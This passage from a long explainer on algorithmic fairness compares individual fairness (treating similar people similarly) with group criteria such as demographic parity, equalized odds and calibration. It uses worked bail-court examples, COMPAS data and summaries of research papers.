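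| Parity and full similarity | 25 percent | 25 percent | 25 percent | 25 percent | 300 |

The policies in the last three rows all detain 250 people from each group. Fair affirmative action allows 50 fewer reoffences than the lottery, but 40 more than separate thresholds, because 100 of the people it detains from A are low-risk. Separate thresholds also meet the Lipschitz condition within each group here, so the extra 40 reoffences need some justification.

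One benefit is that all 1,500 low-risk defendants have the same chance of detention, whatever their group. Under separate thresholds, a low-risk person is safe from detention in A but not in B. The other benefit is protection against a hostile decision-maker. If a court only had to satisfy parity and treat similar people similarly within each group, it could harm A by detaining 250 of its low-risk members and releasing all its high-risk ones, while choosing sensibly in B. Fair affirmative action prevents this because the court makes rules only for B, and people in A inherit them. Dwork and colleagues add that the calculation can leave out the decision-maker's losses from S, for instance if the decision-maker knows little about that group.

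High-risk people are still treated very unequally. Those in B are certain to go to jail, while those in A have a 37.5 percent chance, although the metric puts no distance between them. Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on the average size of such violations. The violation for each member of S is the largest amount by which the difference in treatment between that person and someone outside S exceeds the distance between them. The average violation across S cannot be greater than the average distance in the matching. In the example, the violation is 0.625 for the high-risk people in A and 0 for the others, so the average is 0.25, which is within the limit of 0.3.

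The result also depends on which group the procedure matches to the other. If B takes the role of S, the court detains 62.5 percent of high-risk people in both groups, no low-risk people in A and about 21 percent of low-risk people in B. The expected number of reoffences falls to 225. For most policies, the history of discrimination would determine which group is S, but a court applying the method to men and women would have to justify its choice.

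Dwork compared the procedure with a Texas rule that guarantees the top students at every high school a place at any state university, including the one in Austin. She also compared it with a proposal by the economist John Roemer to group students by their mothers' education and select those in each group who spend the most hours on homework. Roemer's reason, which Dwork told Quanta Magazine she found moving, was that students from homes with little education may never have seen anyone study for long hours and may not know that it is possible. The Texas comparison is only approximate in the court example, because taking the riskiest quarter of each group would mean using separate thresholds and detaining no low-risk people from A.

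### Changing the metric

One can also change the metric so that treating similar people similarly produces equal rates. Dwork and colleagues link this to a common argument for affirmative action, that measured differences partly reflect unequal access to resources. On that view, the metric should count the strongest members of S as similar to the strongest members of the majority, even if their scores are lower. One could then look for a new metric that makes the Earthmover distance between the groups small while staying as close as possible to the old one.

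Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, uses this possibility to argue that parity and individual fairness do not rest on opposed principles. Suppose a college concludes that hardship costs applicants from one group 100 points on an admissions test. It can build the correction into the metric by treating an applicant from that group with 1,500 points like an applicant from the other group with 1,600. Or it can require equal admission rates, if it believes that hardship explains the whole gap between the groups. Both choices depend chiefly on a judgement about what causes the gap.

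Binns also points out that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is empty until someone specifies which likenesses count. A similarity rule gives everyone at the same point in the metric the same treatment, so it doesn't assess people as individuals the way a judge might by looking into their particular circumstances. In the court example, all 500 people at 50 percent risk are treated the same, even if one of them has just found a job and moved away from the friends who got him into trouble.

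Friedler and colleagues distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the measurements that stand in for them. For example, a parole board might want to know how inclined a prisoner is to commit crimes, but see only the prisoner's age and family history. Treating people with similar records similarly guarantees that people who really are alike are treated similarly only if the records are accurate. Friedler and colleagues call this assumption "what you see is what you get". Parity fits a different assumption, "we're all equal", which holds that the groups do not differ in the underlying quality, or that a decision-maker should act as if they did not. If that assumption is false, equalizing the groups' rates works against the group that would otherwise do better.

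For risk scores, this brings back the problem of label bias. If police arrest members of A twice as readily as members of B for the same conduct, a recorded risk of 50 percent in A corresponds to 25 percent in B, and an accurate metric would treat people with those scores as alike. A metric based on the raw scores would put them 25 points apart and carry the bias into every decision. Unlike parity, individual fairness requires someone to decide how similar each pair of defendants is. Dwork told Quanta Magazine that she did not think people could agree on who should be treated similarly to whom, and that the best course was to publish the metric and let them argue about it.

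## Experiments that try to supply the similarity metric

Dwork and colleagues admitted in 2011 that justifying access to a similarity metric was among the hardest parts of their proposal. Hardt and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a suitable metric can be hard to find, and Berk and colleagues thought in 2017 that nobody could yet apply the proposal in criminal justice. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026), Olson, Deng and colleagues still describe the missing metric as the bottleneck that has kept individual fairness from wide adoption.

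### Asking experts about pairs

The most direct method is to ask experts how far apart two people are. If they could answer for every pair, the linear program from 2011 could use their answers as its metric, and its solution would be guaranteed to satisfy the Lipschitz condition under that metric. But a court with 2,000 defendants would need about two million answers, and few people could say whether two defendants are 0.5 or 0.6 apart. Such differences matter because, in the court example, each extra 0.1 of distance between the high-risk and low-risk bands prevented another 15 expected reoffences.

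Several researchers have tried methods that don't require a full similarity metric in advance. As Olson and colleagues recount, Kim and colleagues (2018) designed an algorithm that needs the distances for only a small number of pairs. Gillen and colleagues (2018) learned the metric from the objections of an arbiter who can recognize unfair decisions. Jung and colleagues (2019) replaced distances with judgments about whether one person should be treated better than another. They tested this by asking volunteers about pairs of people from the COMPAS records.

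### Learning from comparisons

Olson and colleagues ask experts a question that is easier to answer: is person *i* more similar to person *j* or to person *k*? Experts can make mistakes, and the method assumes that they make more of them when the two distances are close. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons,

P(the expert picks k) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−g</sup>), where g = d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²

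If the squared distances are equal, the expert picks at random. If they differ by 1, the expert picks the nearer person 73 percent of the time, and this rises to 95 percent if they differ by 3.

The method also assumes that the metric is a *Mahalanobis distance*, a straight-line distance in which some facts count for more than others. With two facts, the squared distance might be 0.01 times the squared difference in age plus 0.25 times the squared difference in prior convictions. A difference of ten years in age would then count as much as a difference of two convictions. The method has to find these weights, including any for combinations of facts.

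An existing ranking method first turns the answers into a rough distance for every pair, which gives a first guess at the weights. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights in small steps to make the experts' answers more probable. The first guess is necessary because gradient descent is reliable only when it starts close to the true weights. Olson and colleagues prove that after T steps with n people, the error is at most a constant times e<sup>−T</sup> + 1/n.

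That guarantee assumes that experts answer a fixed share of all possible questions, and the number of possible questions grows with the cube of the number of people. The main simulation used 120 imaginary people and answers to half of all the questions, or about 840,000 (counting a question twice if *j* and *k* swap places). At ten seconds per answer, an expert would need more than 2,300 hours.

A less obvious difficulty is the scale of the metric. Comparisons show which of two distances is larger, but not how large either one is. The model infers the size from how consistently the experts answer, so a panel that rarely disagrees will produce longer distances than one that often does. Longer distances allow a court to treat people more differently, but the experts' consistency doesn't show how much difference in treatment is fair. An earlier method by Ilvento would settle the scale with a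 few questions that require numerical answers, but it needed perfect answers to the comparisons.

Olson and colleagues drew a "true" metric at random, simulated the answers instead of asking human experts, and checked whether their method could recover the metric. It did so quickly on nine artificial datasets and five real ones, which included records on employment, diabetes and credit card default. On each of the 14, they also trained a neural network to be fair under the estimated metric and tested it under the true one.

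Their main test moves each person's data point a short distance in the direction that increases the network's error most, and takes the ratio of the errors before and after. A ratio near 1 means the network treats neighbours alike. In 13 of the 14 datasets, the ratios under the two metrics differed by 0.6 percent or less. In the other, a dataset on crime, they differed by 6 percent.

This ratio is an average, whereas the Lipschitz condition applies to every pair. A stricter test is to find the pair whose treatment differs most relative to the distance between them. In the credit card data, the largest such figure was 2.5 under the estimated metric and 0.9 under the true one. In one artificial dataset it was 13.6 under the estimated metric and 26.1 under the true one, so the estimated metric understated the worst disparity by about half. Olson and colleagues point out that a maximum is unstable,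 especially when the distance in the denominator is tiny. That is a good statistical reason to prefer the average, but an average can hide very unequal treatment of a particular pair.

### A graph of similar people

A researcher can also link people whose records are close instead of consulting experts. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, link two people if the distance between their records is below a cutoff. During training, they penalize the squared difference between each person's prediction and the average for that person's neighbours. A heavier penalty makes neighbours' predictions more alike.

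If all linked pairs satisfy the Lipschitz condition, nobody's prediction can be far from their neighbours' average. The reverse does not hold, because differences can cancel out. A defendant with a predicted risk of 50 percent and two neighbours at 0 and 100 percent matches the neighbours' average exactly, though neither neighbour has a similar prediction. Zhao and Ng therefore also measure the differences between linked people directly.

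One of their datasets was COMPAS, with 7,214 people and a record of who reoffended within two years. The predicted probabilities of linked people differed by 28 percentage points on average without a penalty, and by 9 points with the heaviest penalty. This reduction means little by itself, since a model that gave every defendant the same probability would bring the difference to zero.

The loss of accuracy depended on the weight of the penalty. Zhao and Ng compared 13 settings of the penalty for one version of the method. For each of the four lightest, including no penalty at all, some heavier penalty did at least as well on both similarity and accuracy, and better on one. Among the other nine, more similarity meant less accuracy. A moderate penalty on COMPAS thus seems not to reduce accuracy, while a heavy one does.

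They also used records of 432 released prisoners to predict how soon each would be arrested again. Given two people, the model without a penalty put them in the right order 56 percent of the time, averaged over five runs. A heavy penalty raised this to 64 percent, probably because the original model was very poor. In one run, its predicted arrest rates for linked people typically differed by a factor of about 300, which must have been mostly noise. On a similarly small set of heart patients, the same penalty lowered the figure from 67 to 54 percent, so similar treatment does not reliably improve predictions in small samples.

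The results also depend on the graph's definition of similarity. Before measuring distances, Zhao and Ng remove the directions in which the averages of the sensitive groups differ. If one group has more prior arrests on average, some of the difference in arrests between two defendants no longer counts. This preprocessing step builds in something like the assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal". The cutoff for counting as a neighbour also matters a great deal, because all neighbours within it have nearly equal weight. Closer neighbours are supposed to count for more, but at the chosen settings the most distant one still has 97.5 percent of the weight of an identical person.

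Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, treat each link as a constraint and let predictions spread between neighbours as heat spreads through metal. The predictions are guaranteed to converge to the set that satisfies all the constraints with the least change. In the simplest version, a chain of linked defendants with risks of 10 percent, 12 percent, 14 percent and so on up to 50 percent will all end up with the same prediction unless somebody stops the process early. People in separate clusters never affect each other, so the researchers add points to the graph that connect whole groups.

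Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use the straight-line distance between records as their similarity metric "for simplicity", and write that a proper choice requires deep knowledge of the field. When they measure the Lipschitz condition, they ignore the worst 1 percent of pairs, which is about 5,000 pairs among 1,000 defendants.

### Small changes to a record

Another approach is to check how much a prediction moves when a person's record changes slightly. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that requiring a change of size ρ to move a prediction by at most a constant times ρ is equivalent to the Lipschitz condition. Similar people must then get similar predictions, because turning one person's record into another's takes a change equal to the distance between them. The guarantee is therefore as strong as the original,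 but someone still has to choose a metric to determine which changes are small, including how a year of age compares with a prior conviction.

Demographic parity is also a kind of stability under changes in the mix of groups. Suppose a court detains 40 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B. Its overall detention rate will rise from 10 to 40 percent as the share of defendants from A rises from none to all. Under parity, the overall rate stays the same whatever the mix. Taturyan and colleagues use this result to train models for places with different populations. They test the models on COMPAS and other datasets, but only for group criteria, and leave methods for individual fairness to later work.

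### A tolerance that moves with the model

An auditor with an agreed way of measuring distance still has to choose how large a difference in treatment to tolerate. Ding, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, found that audits often derive this tolerance from distances inside the model under test. A model can then look fairer because it stretches those distances, without treating people any more alike.

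One study examined models that make several predictions from one hospital record, such as the risk of death and the length of stay. The audit counts only the part of a difference that exceeds a tolerance. On MIMIC-III, a database of hospital patients, the tolerances for four training methods ranged from 0.275 to 0.416. A difference of 0.45 would count as 0.175 under the strictest tolerance and 0.034 under the loosest, about a fifth as much.

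On a second hospital database, eICU, Ding and colleagues ranked seven methods from fairest to least fair, first with each model's own tolerance and then with one fixed tolerance for all. Four of them fared as follows:

| Method | Rank with its own tolerance | Rank with a fixed tolerance | Average excess with a fixed tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATS | 7 | 1 | 0.300 |
| FairGrad | 1 | 2 | 0.307 |
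| GradNorm | 6 | 3 | 0.307 |
| ReLiF | 5 | 5 | 0.316 |

ReLiF is Ding and colleagues' own method. CATS moves from last place to first, but the scores in the last column are close together. They come from three runs per method, and the gap between first and fifth place is about as large as the variation between runs for some of the methods. It is safer to conclude that a ranking based on moving tolerances means little than that CATS is the fairest method.

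The audit also does not directly address Dwork and colleagues' question of whether a classifier treats similar people similarly. It draws two patients at random and compares one patient's prediction on one task with the other's prediction on a different task, so the patients need not be similar. The warning about tolerances still applies to any test of similar treatment, because a model's developer could pass the test by choosing a convenient scale. Ding and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance once, from reference data, before comparing any models.

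Among these 2026 studies, only Zhao and Ng tested individual fairness on the records of individual defendants or prisoners. Olson and colleagues used crime data on whole communities, and Ding and colleagues used hospital records and images. None of the 2026 experiments involved asking people how similar two defendants are.

### Does the metric assume what it should test?

The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021) that similar treatment is not enough for fairness, an objection that better experiments would not answer. The Lipschitz condition only compares people's treatment with that of others, so a court can satisfy it while treating everyone wrongly, for example by jailing them all.

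Fleisher also objected that the metric already contains the moral judgements that a test of fairness is supposed to check. For example, two defendants might differ only in their number of prior arrests, perhaps because police patrol one defendant's neighbourhood more heavily. The test allows the court to treat them very differently if the metric counts arrests, but requires it to treat them alike if the metric doesn't. Whoever drew up the metric has already decided whether arrests are a fair reason for detention, and the test can only confirm that the court followed that decision.

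When the metric is learned from experts, the experts make this judgement. If they regard black defendants as more alike, or more like people with serious records, their answers will reflect that view. Olson and colleagues' theorem would then guarantee that the learned metric closely approximates a prejudiced one.

The best reply is that a public metric at least exposes these judgements. Every court compares defendants, usually without stating how. If a legislature announced that ten years of age count as much as two convictions, a defence lawyer could dispute the figure, and anyone could check whether the court applied it in every case. This reply concedes Fleisher's point that the metric cannot define fairness, but holds that it is still useful as a written standard.

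The reply works only if people can understand the metric. In Olson and colleagues' experiments, a person's record is 20 numbers. In the real datasets, each number combines many of the original facts, and the metric is a table of 210 different weights. A legislature could publish that table, but hardly anyone could tell which moral judgements it contains. A metric based on risk alone is much easier to debate, though it inherits any label bias in the scores.

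### How much parity a similarity rule allows

A court that had settled on a metric might still want equal detention rates. The best predictions under parity generally break the Lipschitz condition. However, Xu and Strohmer also worked out in 2024 how much a looser rule would allow. Under this rule, if two people's original predictions differ by less than ε, their final results must differ by less than δ, where δ can be larger than ε.

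The best correction for parity satisfies the looser rule if it moves no prediction by more than (δ − ε)/2. Two people who start less than ε apart can each move by that amount in opposite directions and still end up less than δ apart. In the earlier college example, parity raised each man's predicted grade by 0.2 points and lowered each woman's by the same amount. If the college counts applicants within 0.1 points of each other as similar, it must let their results differ by up to 0.5. No weaker condition is enough without further information about the groups, because when two groups have the same bell-shaped spread and different averages, the correction can widen the gap between similar people by the full δ − ε.

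A college that found 0.5 too much could settle for partial parity. If L is the largest change that full parity would require, the college can stay within the rule as long as it leaves at least this share of the original gap between the groups:

1 − (δ − ε) / 2L

With δ at 0.3, the share is one half. The college would move each prediction by 0.1 points, leaving the men's predictions 0.2 points below the women's instead of 0.4.

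Xu and Strohmer's results concern graded predictions, but the court example shows a similar trade-off for detention. With 500 places, full parity under separate thresholds meant detaining every high-risk person in group B and 62.5 percent of those in group A. A similarity rule that allowed this would have to let people with the same risk differ by 37.5 percentage points in their chance of detention, which is hard to call similar treatment. If the court closed only half of the 30-point gap in detention rates, it would detain 325 people from A and 175 from B. The largest difference between people with the same risk would fall to about 19 points, and the expected number of reoffences would be 180, compared with 210 under full parity and 150 under the single threshold.

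## Later group criteria and whether they escape the critique

A similarity metric is hard to find, so many researchers who accepted the critique of parity kept comparing groups but compared them on different quantities. As with parity, one can ask whether each criterion they proposed could make a court detain someone whose risk is low or release someone whose risk is high.

The earlier example of the court with imperfect scores is convenient for testing these criteria. Group A has 400 people at 50 percent risk and 600 at 10 percent, group B has 100 at 50 percent and 900 at 10 percent, and the court has 500 places.

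### Descriptions that hide the group

Three of the five people who wrote *Fairness Through Awareness*, Richard Zemel, Toniann Pitassi and Cynthia Dwork, soon returned to parity. In 2013 they and two colleagues published *Learning Fair Representations*. Its method is the one that later scrambled the ranking of high earners in Goethals and colleagues' test. As Hardt and colleagues describe it, the method replaces each person's record with a new description that is independent of group membership but keeps as much of the other information as possible. Any decision rule that uses only these descriptions will satisfy parity.

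In the court example, the simplest description of each person would be one of two codes. Independence means that the method must give each code to the same share of A as of B. Suppose a quarter of each group gets code 1. To keep as much information about risk as possible, the method should give that code to 250 high-risk people in A, and to all 100 high-risk people and 150 low-risk people in B. A court that detains everyone with code 1 then makes the same decisions as under parity with separate thresholds, and 210 reoffences follow.

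The court also knows less than it did before. Code 1 means a risk of 50 percent in A and an average of 26 percent in B, and someone who sees only the codes cannot tell these apart. One advantage is that an employer who sees only codes cannot deliberately pick out the weakest members of a group. But all the forced mistakes remain, built into the description before the court decides anything.

### Why equalized odds allows perfect foresight

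Hardt and colleagues replied most directly to the 2011 critique, presenting equalized odds as a criterion without the flaws of parity. Like the similarity metric, equalized odds depends on the task, but it does so through the recorded outcome, without requiring anyone to judge which facts make two people alike.

A court with perfect foresight detains everyone who would reoffend and nobody else. Its true positive rate is 100 percent and its false positive rate is zero in every group, however much the base rates differ, so it satisfies equalized odds. Ramnarayan (2018) makes the general point in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* that when base rates differ, demographic parity rules out a classifier that predicts every outcome correctly, while equalized odds allows it.

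Equalized odds also rules out the self-fulfilling prophecy. The employer hired at the same overall rate from both groups, but he hired a third of the qualified majority applicants and none of the qualified applicants from the protected group.

### What happens without foresight

With a single threshold, the court in the example detains 77 percent of the people in A who would reoffend and 36 percent of those in B. Among people who would not reoffend, it detains 27 percent in A and 6 percent in B. B's low-risk band is so large that it contains most of the group's future reoffenders, so the court detains a smaller share of them even though it treats B no more leniently.

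Hardt and colleagues propose leaving the scores unchanged and adjusting the decisions based on them. For each group, they plot a curve of the false positive rate against the true positive rate at every possible threshold. If only one rate has to match across groups, the court can pick a point on each curve where that rate is the same. With finely graded scores, this takes one threshold per group.

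Equalized odds is harder to achieve because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate have to match across groups. The groups' ROC curves may not meet anywhere useful, in which case the court has to use a point on or below all of them. It can reach a point below a curve by randomizing some decisions. Hardt and colleagues give each group two thresholds in their lending example. Everyone above the higher threshold gets a loan, nobody below the lower one does, and people in between get one with some probability.

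The best rules for the court, with all 500 places filled, are as follows. The middle columns give the share of each band that the court detains.

| Rule | High-risk, A | Low-risk, A | High-risk, B | Low-risk, B | Expected reoffences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 100 percent | 0 percent | 100 percent | 0 percent | 150 |
| Predictive equality | 69 percent | 0 percent | 100 percent | 14 percent | 199 |
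| Demographic parity | 62.5 percent | 0 percent | 100 percent | 17 percent | 210 |
| Equalized odds | 57 percent | 6 percent | 100 percent | 15 percent | 219 |

In a bail hearing, equal opportunity amounts to predictive equality, which requires the same kind of exchange as parity on a slightly smaller scale. It means releasing about 123 high-risk people from A and detaining low-risk people from B in their place.

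Equalized odds detains about 37 low-risk people from A while releasing about 172 high-risk people from the same group, which the best rule under parity never does. At the resulting false positive rate of about 20 percent, the court could use the scores to catch 57 percent of A's reoffenders but only 45 percent of B's. To make these rates equal, it has to ignore some of what it knows about A. Hardt and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that such a classifier "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group".

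The order of the last two rows depends on the court filling every place. If it can leave places empty and treats the harm of each detention as equal to that of 0.3 violent crimes, its best rule under equalized odds detains about 402 people and has a total utility of about 46, compared with 40 for the best rule under parity. Hardt's lender also lost less profit under equalized odds than under parity. Either way, a criterion that a perfect predictor satisfies with no loss of utility can still cause a large loss for an imperfect one, and courts have only imperfect predictors.

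In the Broward County records, equal false positive rates require almost the same distortion as parity. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which makes 25 percent the best threshold for everybody. Equal false positive rates then call for thresholds of 17 and 31 percent, and demographic parity for 16 and 31 percent. (They attach the lower figures to black defendants, but go on to say that white defendants face too strict a standard, so they seem to have swapped the groups.)

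### Who pays for poor predictions

Hardt and colleagues argue for accepting the cost. If a lender predicts badly for a small group, a rule that maximizes profit makes members of that group bear the consequences, because the lender fails to recognize the good borrowers among them. Under equalized odds or equal opportunity, the lender loses money instead, and so has a reason to collect better information.

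Corbett-Davies and Goel object that a high false positive rate need not come from poor information. In Broward County, their model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76 percent of the time among black defendants and 75 percent among white defendants, yet the false positive rate is much higher for black defendants. They also show that a court could close the gap by making its predictions worse. They merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants into larger and larger groups and gave everyone in a group its average score, which left fewer people above the 25 percent threshold. The false positive rates became equal when the model ranked a random black reoffender above a random black non-reoffender only 57 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

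This is a serious problem for anyone who requires only equal false positive rates. It is less serious for full equalized odds, which also requires equal true positive rates. Blurring the scores means missing more of the black defendants who do reoffend, so comparing true positive rates would reveal the manipulation.

Hardt and colleagues point out a deeper limit using two situations. In one, a lender's best score combines a relevant record with a fact that merely reveals the applicant's group, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession, and using that fact looks like profiling. In the other, repayment depends only on wealth, the groups differ in wealth, and the best score uses nothing else. The numbers are chosen so that scores, outcomes and group membership have the same joint distribution in both situations. Any test that uses only those three things, including parity, equalized odds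 and calibration, must therefore give the same result for both. For this reason, Hardt and colleagues recommend using their criterion to find cases that need a closer look, and warn against treating it as proof of fairness.

### Calibration against equal error rates

The dispute over COMPAS was between two reasonable-sounding criteria. ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Two papers soon showed that a tool could hardly have met both criteria.

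In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) consider three conditions. Scores must be calibrated in each group, the average score of people who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and the average score of people who do not reoffend must also be the same in both groups. They prove that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

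The court's numbers are enough to show why. Calibration means that if ten people have a score of 30 percent, three of them reoffend, so the ten scores add up to the number of reoffenders. The same is true of a whole group. The scores in A must therefore add up to 260, and those in B to 140. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, then

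740x + 260y = 260

860x + 140y = 140

The first equation gives *x* = 0.35(1 − *y*), and the second gives *x* = 0.16(1 − *y*). Both hold only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect foresight. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool which nearly satisfies all three conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions.

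Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar conflict for tools that only say "high" or "low". If *p* is the base rate,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

In her version of the Broward County data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If a tool had a precision of 60 percent and a true positive rate of 60 percent for both groups, its false positive rate would have to be 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants.

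Chouldechova calculates that if the tool had the same precision for black defendants as the 59 percent observed for white defendants, and also matched the white false positive rate, it would miss about 70 percent of the black defendants who reoffend. She leans towards letting precision differ, for instance by using separate thresholds for the two groups. A defendant could then again be classified as high risk while a riskier defendant from the other group is not.

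Calibration itself never requires such decisions. It applies to scores, and accurate scores satisfy it. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues defend it with a weather forecast in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). A forecaster gives one city an 80 percent chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20 percent chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the wetter city could complain that her two sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days. But nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. Unequal errors of this kind are not evidence of bias, provided the weather was recorded correctly.

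Neither impossibility paper was written to fix the faults that Dwork and colleagues found in parity. Kleinberg and colleagues say that their conditions have some of the same motivation as individual fairness, which they call a stronger notion. Chouldechova cites the 2012 paper only for the term "group fairness", and drops parity because it is "a difficult criterion to motivate" when predicting reoffending.

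### Parity and equalized odds together

Someone who likes both parity and equalized odds might hope to have both. Bargh and colleagues showed in January 2026 what that would take. If equalized odds holds, the groups share a true positive rate *t* and a false positive rate *f*. By the identity that links these rates to the positive rate, the gap between the groups' positive rates is

(p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>) × (t − f)

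Parity requires this to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or *t* equals *f*, meaning the tool flags people who will reoffend at the same rate as people who won't. A lottery does that, with 300 expected reoffences in the court. Kleinberg and colleagues had already noted in 2016 that parity conflicts with their two conditions on average scores, though they did not mention the lottery as an exception.

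Bargh and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a bank that selects promising mortgage applications for closer study, so a positive classification is now favourable. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers who apply would repay on time, as would a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. If the bank selects 70 percent of the reliable applicants and 30 percent of the unreliable ones in both groups, it selects 43 percent of the experienced workers and 34 percent of the young ones. It could instead select 30 percent of each group, still including 70 percent of the reliable applicants in each, but it would then select 10 percent of the unreliable experienced workers and 26 percent of the unreliable young ones.

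An auditor without outcome data cannot tell from selection rates alone whether a tool's error rates are equal across groups. Equal selection rates can conceal unequal error rates, and a tool with the same error rates for every group can still select them at different rates. Bargh and colleagues advise auditors to find out, or at least estimate, whether base rates differ before drawing any conclusion from parity.

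### One threshold and a blurred score

Corbett-Davies and Goel think these conflicts mostly involve criteria nobody should want. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using sex or race if that helps, and apply one threshold to everybody. They see a related idea in the rule that similar people should be treated similarly, which Dwork and colleagues proposed, but complain that Dwork and colleagues neither say how to measure similarity nor consider statistical risk.

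Under a single threshold, the court considers only a person's estimated risk, so the rule cannot require a decision that contradicts that estimate. The decision therefore depends entirely on the estimate, and supporters of the single threshold have themselves shown how someone could abuse this.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant without seeming to discriminate. Black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate, 20 percent, and the official announces that he will detain anyone whose risk score is above 30 percent. He uses prior arrests and other facts to sort black defendants into groups at 10, 20 and 40 percent risk, but ignores those facts for white defendants and scores them all at 20 percent. Suppose there are 100 defendants of each race, with 40 at 10 percent risk, 40 at 20 percent and 20 at 40 percent. The official detains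 20 black defendants and no white ones, although 20 of the white defendants are just as dangerous.

The scores are perfectly calibrated. Among both black and white people who score 20 percent, one in five reoffends. The threshold is also the same for everyone, so the scheme passes both tests that supporters of a single threshold would naturally apply.

A general way to do this is to add random noise to the risk estimates of the group the official favours and then fit a new model to the noisy estimates. The new scores are calibrated, but they cluster around the group's average, and if that average is below the threshold, few or none of the group's members will score above it. Someone who sees only scores and outcomes can't tell whether the official added the noise or the records were poor to begin with.

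Redlining works the same way in reverse, because it gives creditworthy minority applicants the average score of a poor area. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that a discriminator can also exploit labels such as "low", "medium" and "high", which can be calibrated even if he uses different cut-offs for different groups.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues know of no organisation that has done this deliberately, but carelessness could have the same effect. The court that knew little about group C and a good deal about group D was already in this position without ill will. The researchers recommend inspecting the algorithm as well as its decisions, but outsiders can inspect the algorithm only if its owner discloses it.

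### Checking every group an auditor can describe

The blurred score and Dwork and colleagues' "subset targeting" are both possible because a criterion can hold for a group as a whole without holding for its parts. One response is to apply the criterion to a great many overlapping subgroups at once.

Kearns and colleagues did this for parity in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), which lists *Fairness Through Awareness* among its references. Suppose a court has 100 black men, 100 black women, 100 white men and 100 white women, and detains 40 of the black men, 40 of the white women and nobody else. It has detained 20 percent of each race and 20 percent of each sex, so it satisfies parity for both. To catch such patterns, Kearns and colleagues require that for every subgroup *c* in a large collection *C*,

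|P(positive | in c) − P(positive | not in c)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance and the protected attributes define the subgroups. The collection can be far too large to check one by one. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarizes their solution as a game between two programs. A "learner" proposes the most useful classifier it can find, an "auditor" searches for the subgroup with the worst violation, and the learner adjusts. The game converges on the best randomized mixture of classifiers that satisfies the condition.

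The auditor's search is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance whenever such a rule exists. No known method solves this problem efficiently in every case, but ordinary learning software usually works well enough. A 2019 follow-up study found that common correction methods often equalized rates for each attribute separately but left large gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

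Requiring demographic parity for every subgroup in a collection stops an advertiser from targeting part of a protected group, as long as that part is in the collection. It also forces more mistakes, because each added subgroup with a different share of high-risk people adds another rate to equalize. If age counted as a protected attribute, a court would have to detain 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds at nearly the same rate, even though age at arrest is one of the nine factors the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses to predict risk.

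Hébert-Johnson and colleagues extend calibration in the same way but avoid that drawback. They cite Dwork and colleagues on the weaknesses of parity and note a similar weakness in calibration: a lender can give everyone in a group the group's average score and so turn away the members most likely to repay. Their criterion, *multicalibration*, requires scores to be calibrated within every set in a large collection. For each set and each score *v*, the average true risk of the set's members who score *v* must be within a small margin α of *v*, apart from a small fraction of people. The collection might contain every set defined by four facts from the record, or by a small decision tree. The sets may overlap and need not be defined by race or sex.

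The algorithm starts with any scores and looks for people in one of the sets who share a score that is off by more than α on average. It shifts their scores by the size of the error and searches again, until it finds no more such errors. Each shift reduces the average squared distance between the scores and the true risks, so the process must end, and the final scores are at least as accurate as the original ones. Because the algorithm reuses the same data, it could start to fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guard against this with tools from differential privacy.

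The algorithm would correct the blurred scores if the 20 dangerous white defendants were those with three or more prior arrests and the collection included that set. It would find that people in the set with a score of 20 percent reoffend 40 percent of the time. It would raise their scores to 40 percent, then lower the scores of the other 80 to 15 percent, their true average. Twenty people of each race would then score above the 30 percent threshold. The search is again as hard as weak agnostic learning, and it can only find reasonably large sets that someone can define from the record.

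Multicalibration never forces a decision against risk, because the true risks satisfy it for any collection of sets. For the same reason, it only partly protects against subset targeting. It prevents a lender from overlooking the good borrowers in a group, but an advertiser with excellent scores could still use them to reach the likely customers in one group and the unlikely ones in another. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues aim only to prevent the learning process from adding bias, and set aside any already in the data. A multicalibrated score trained on arrests therefore predicts arrests accurately in every subgroup it covers, including those the police watch most closely.

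## Arguments and simulations in defence of equal rates

Calibration, equalized odds and the single threshold all rely on recorded outcomes, which in criminal justice are mostly arrests. Demographic parity does not take outcomes into account, which is an advantage if the records are badly wrong, though its critics treat it as a defect.

### Scores built on arrests

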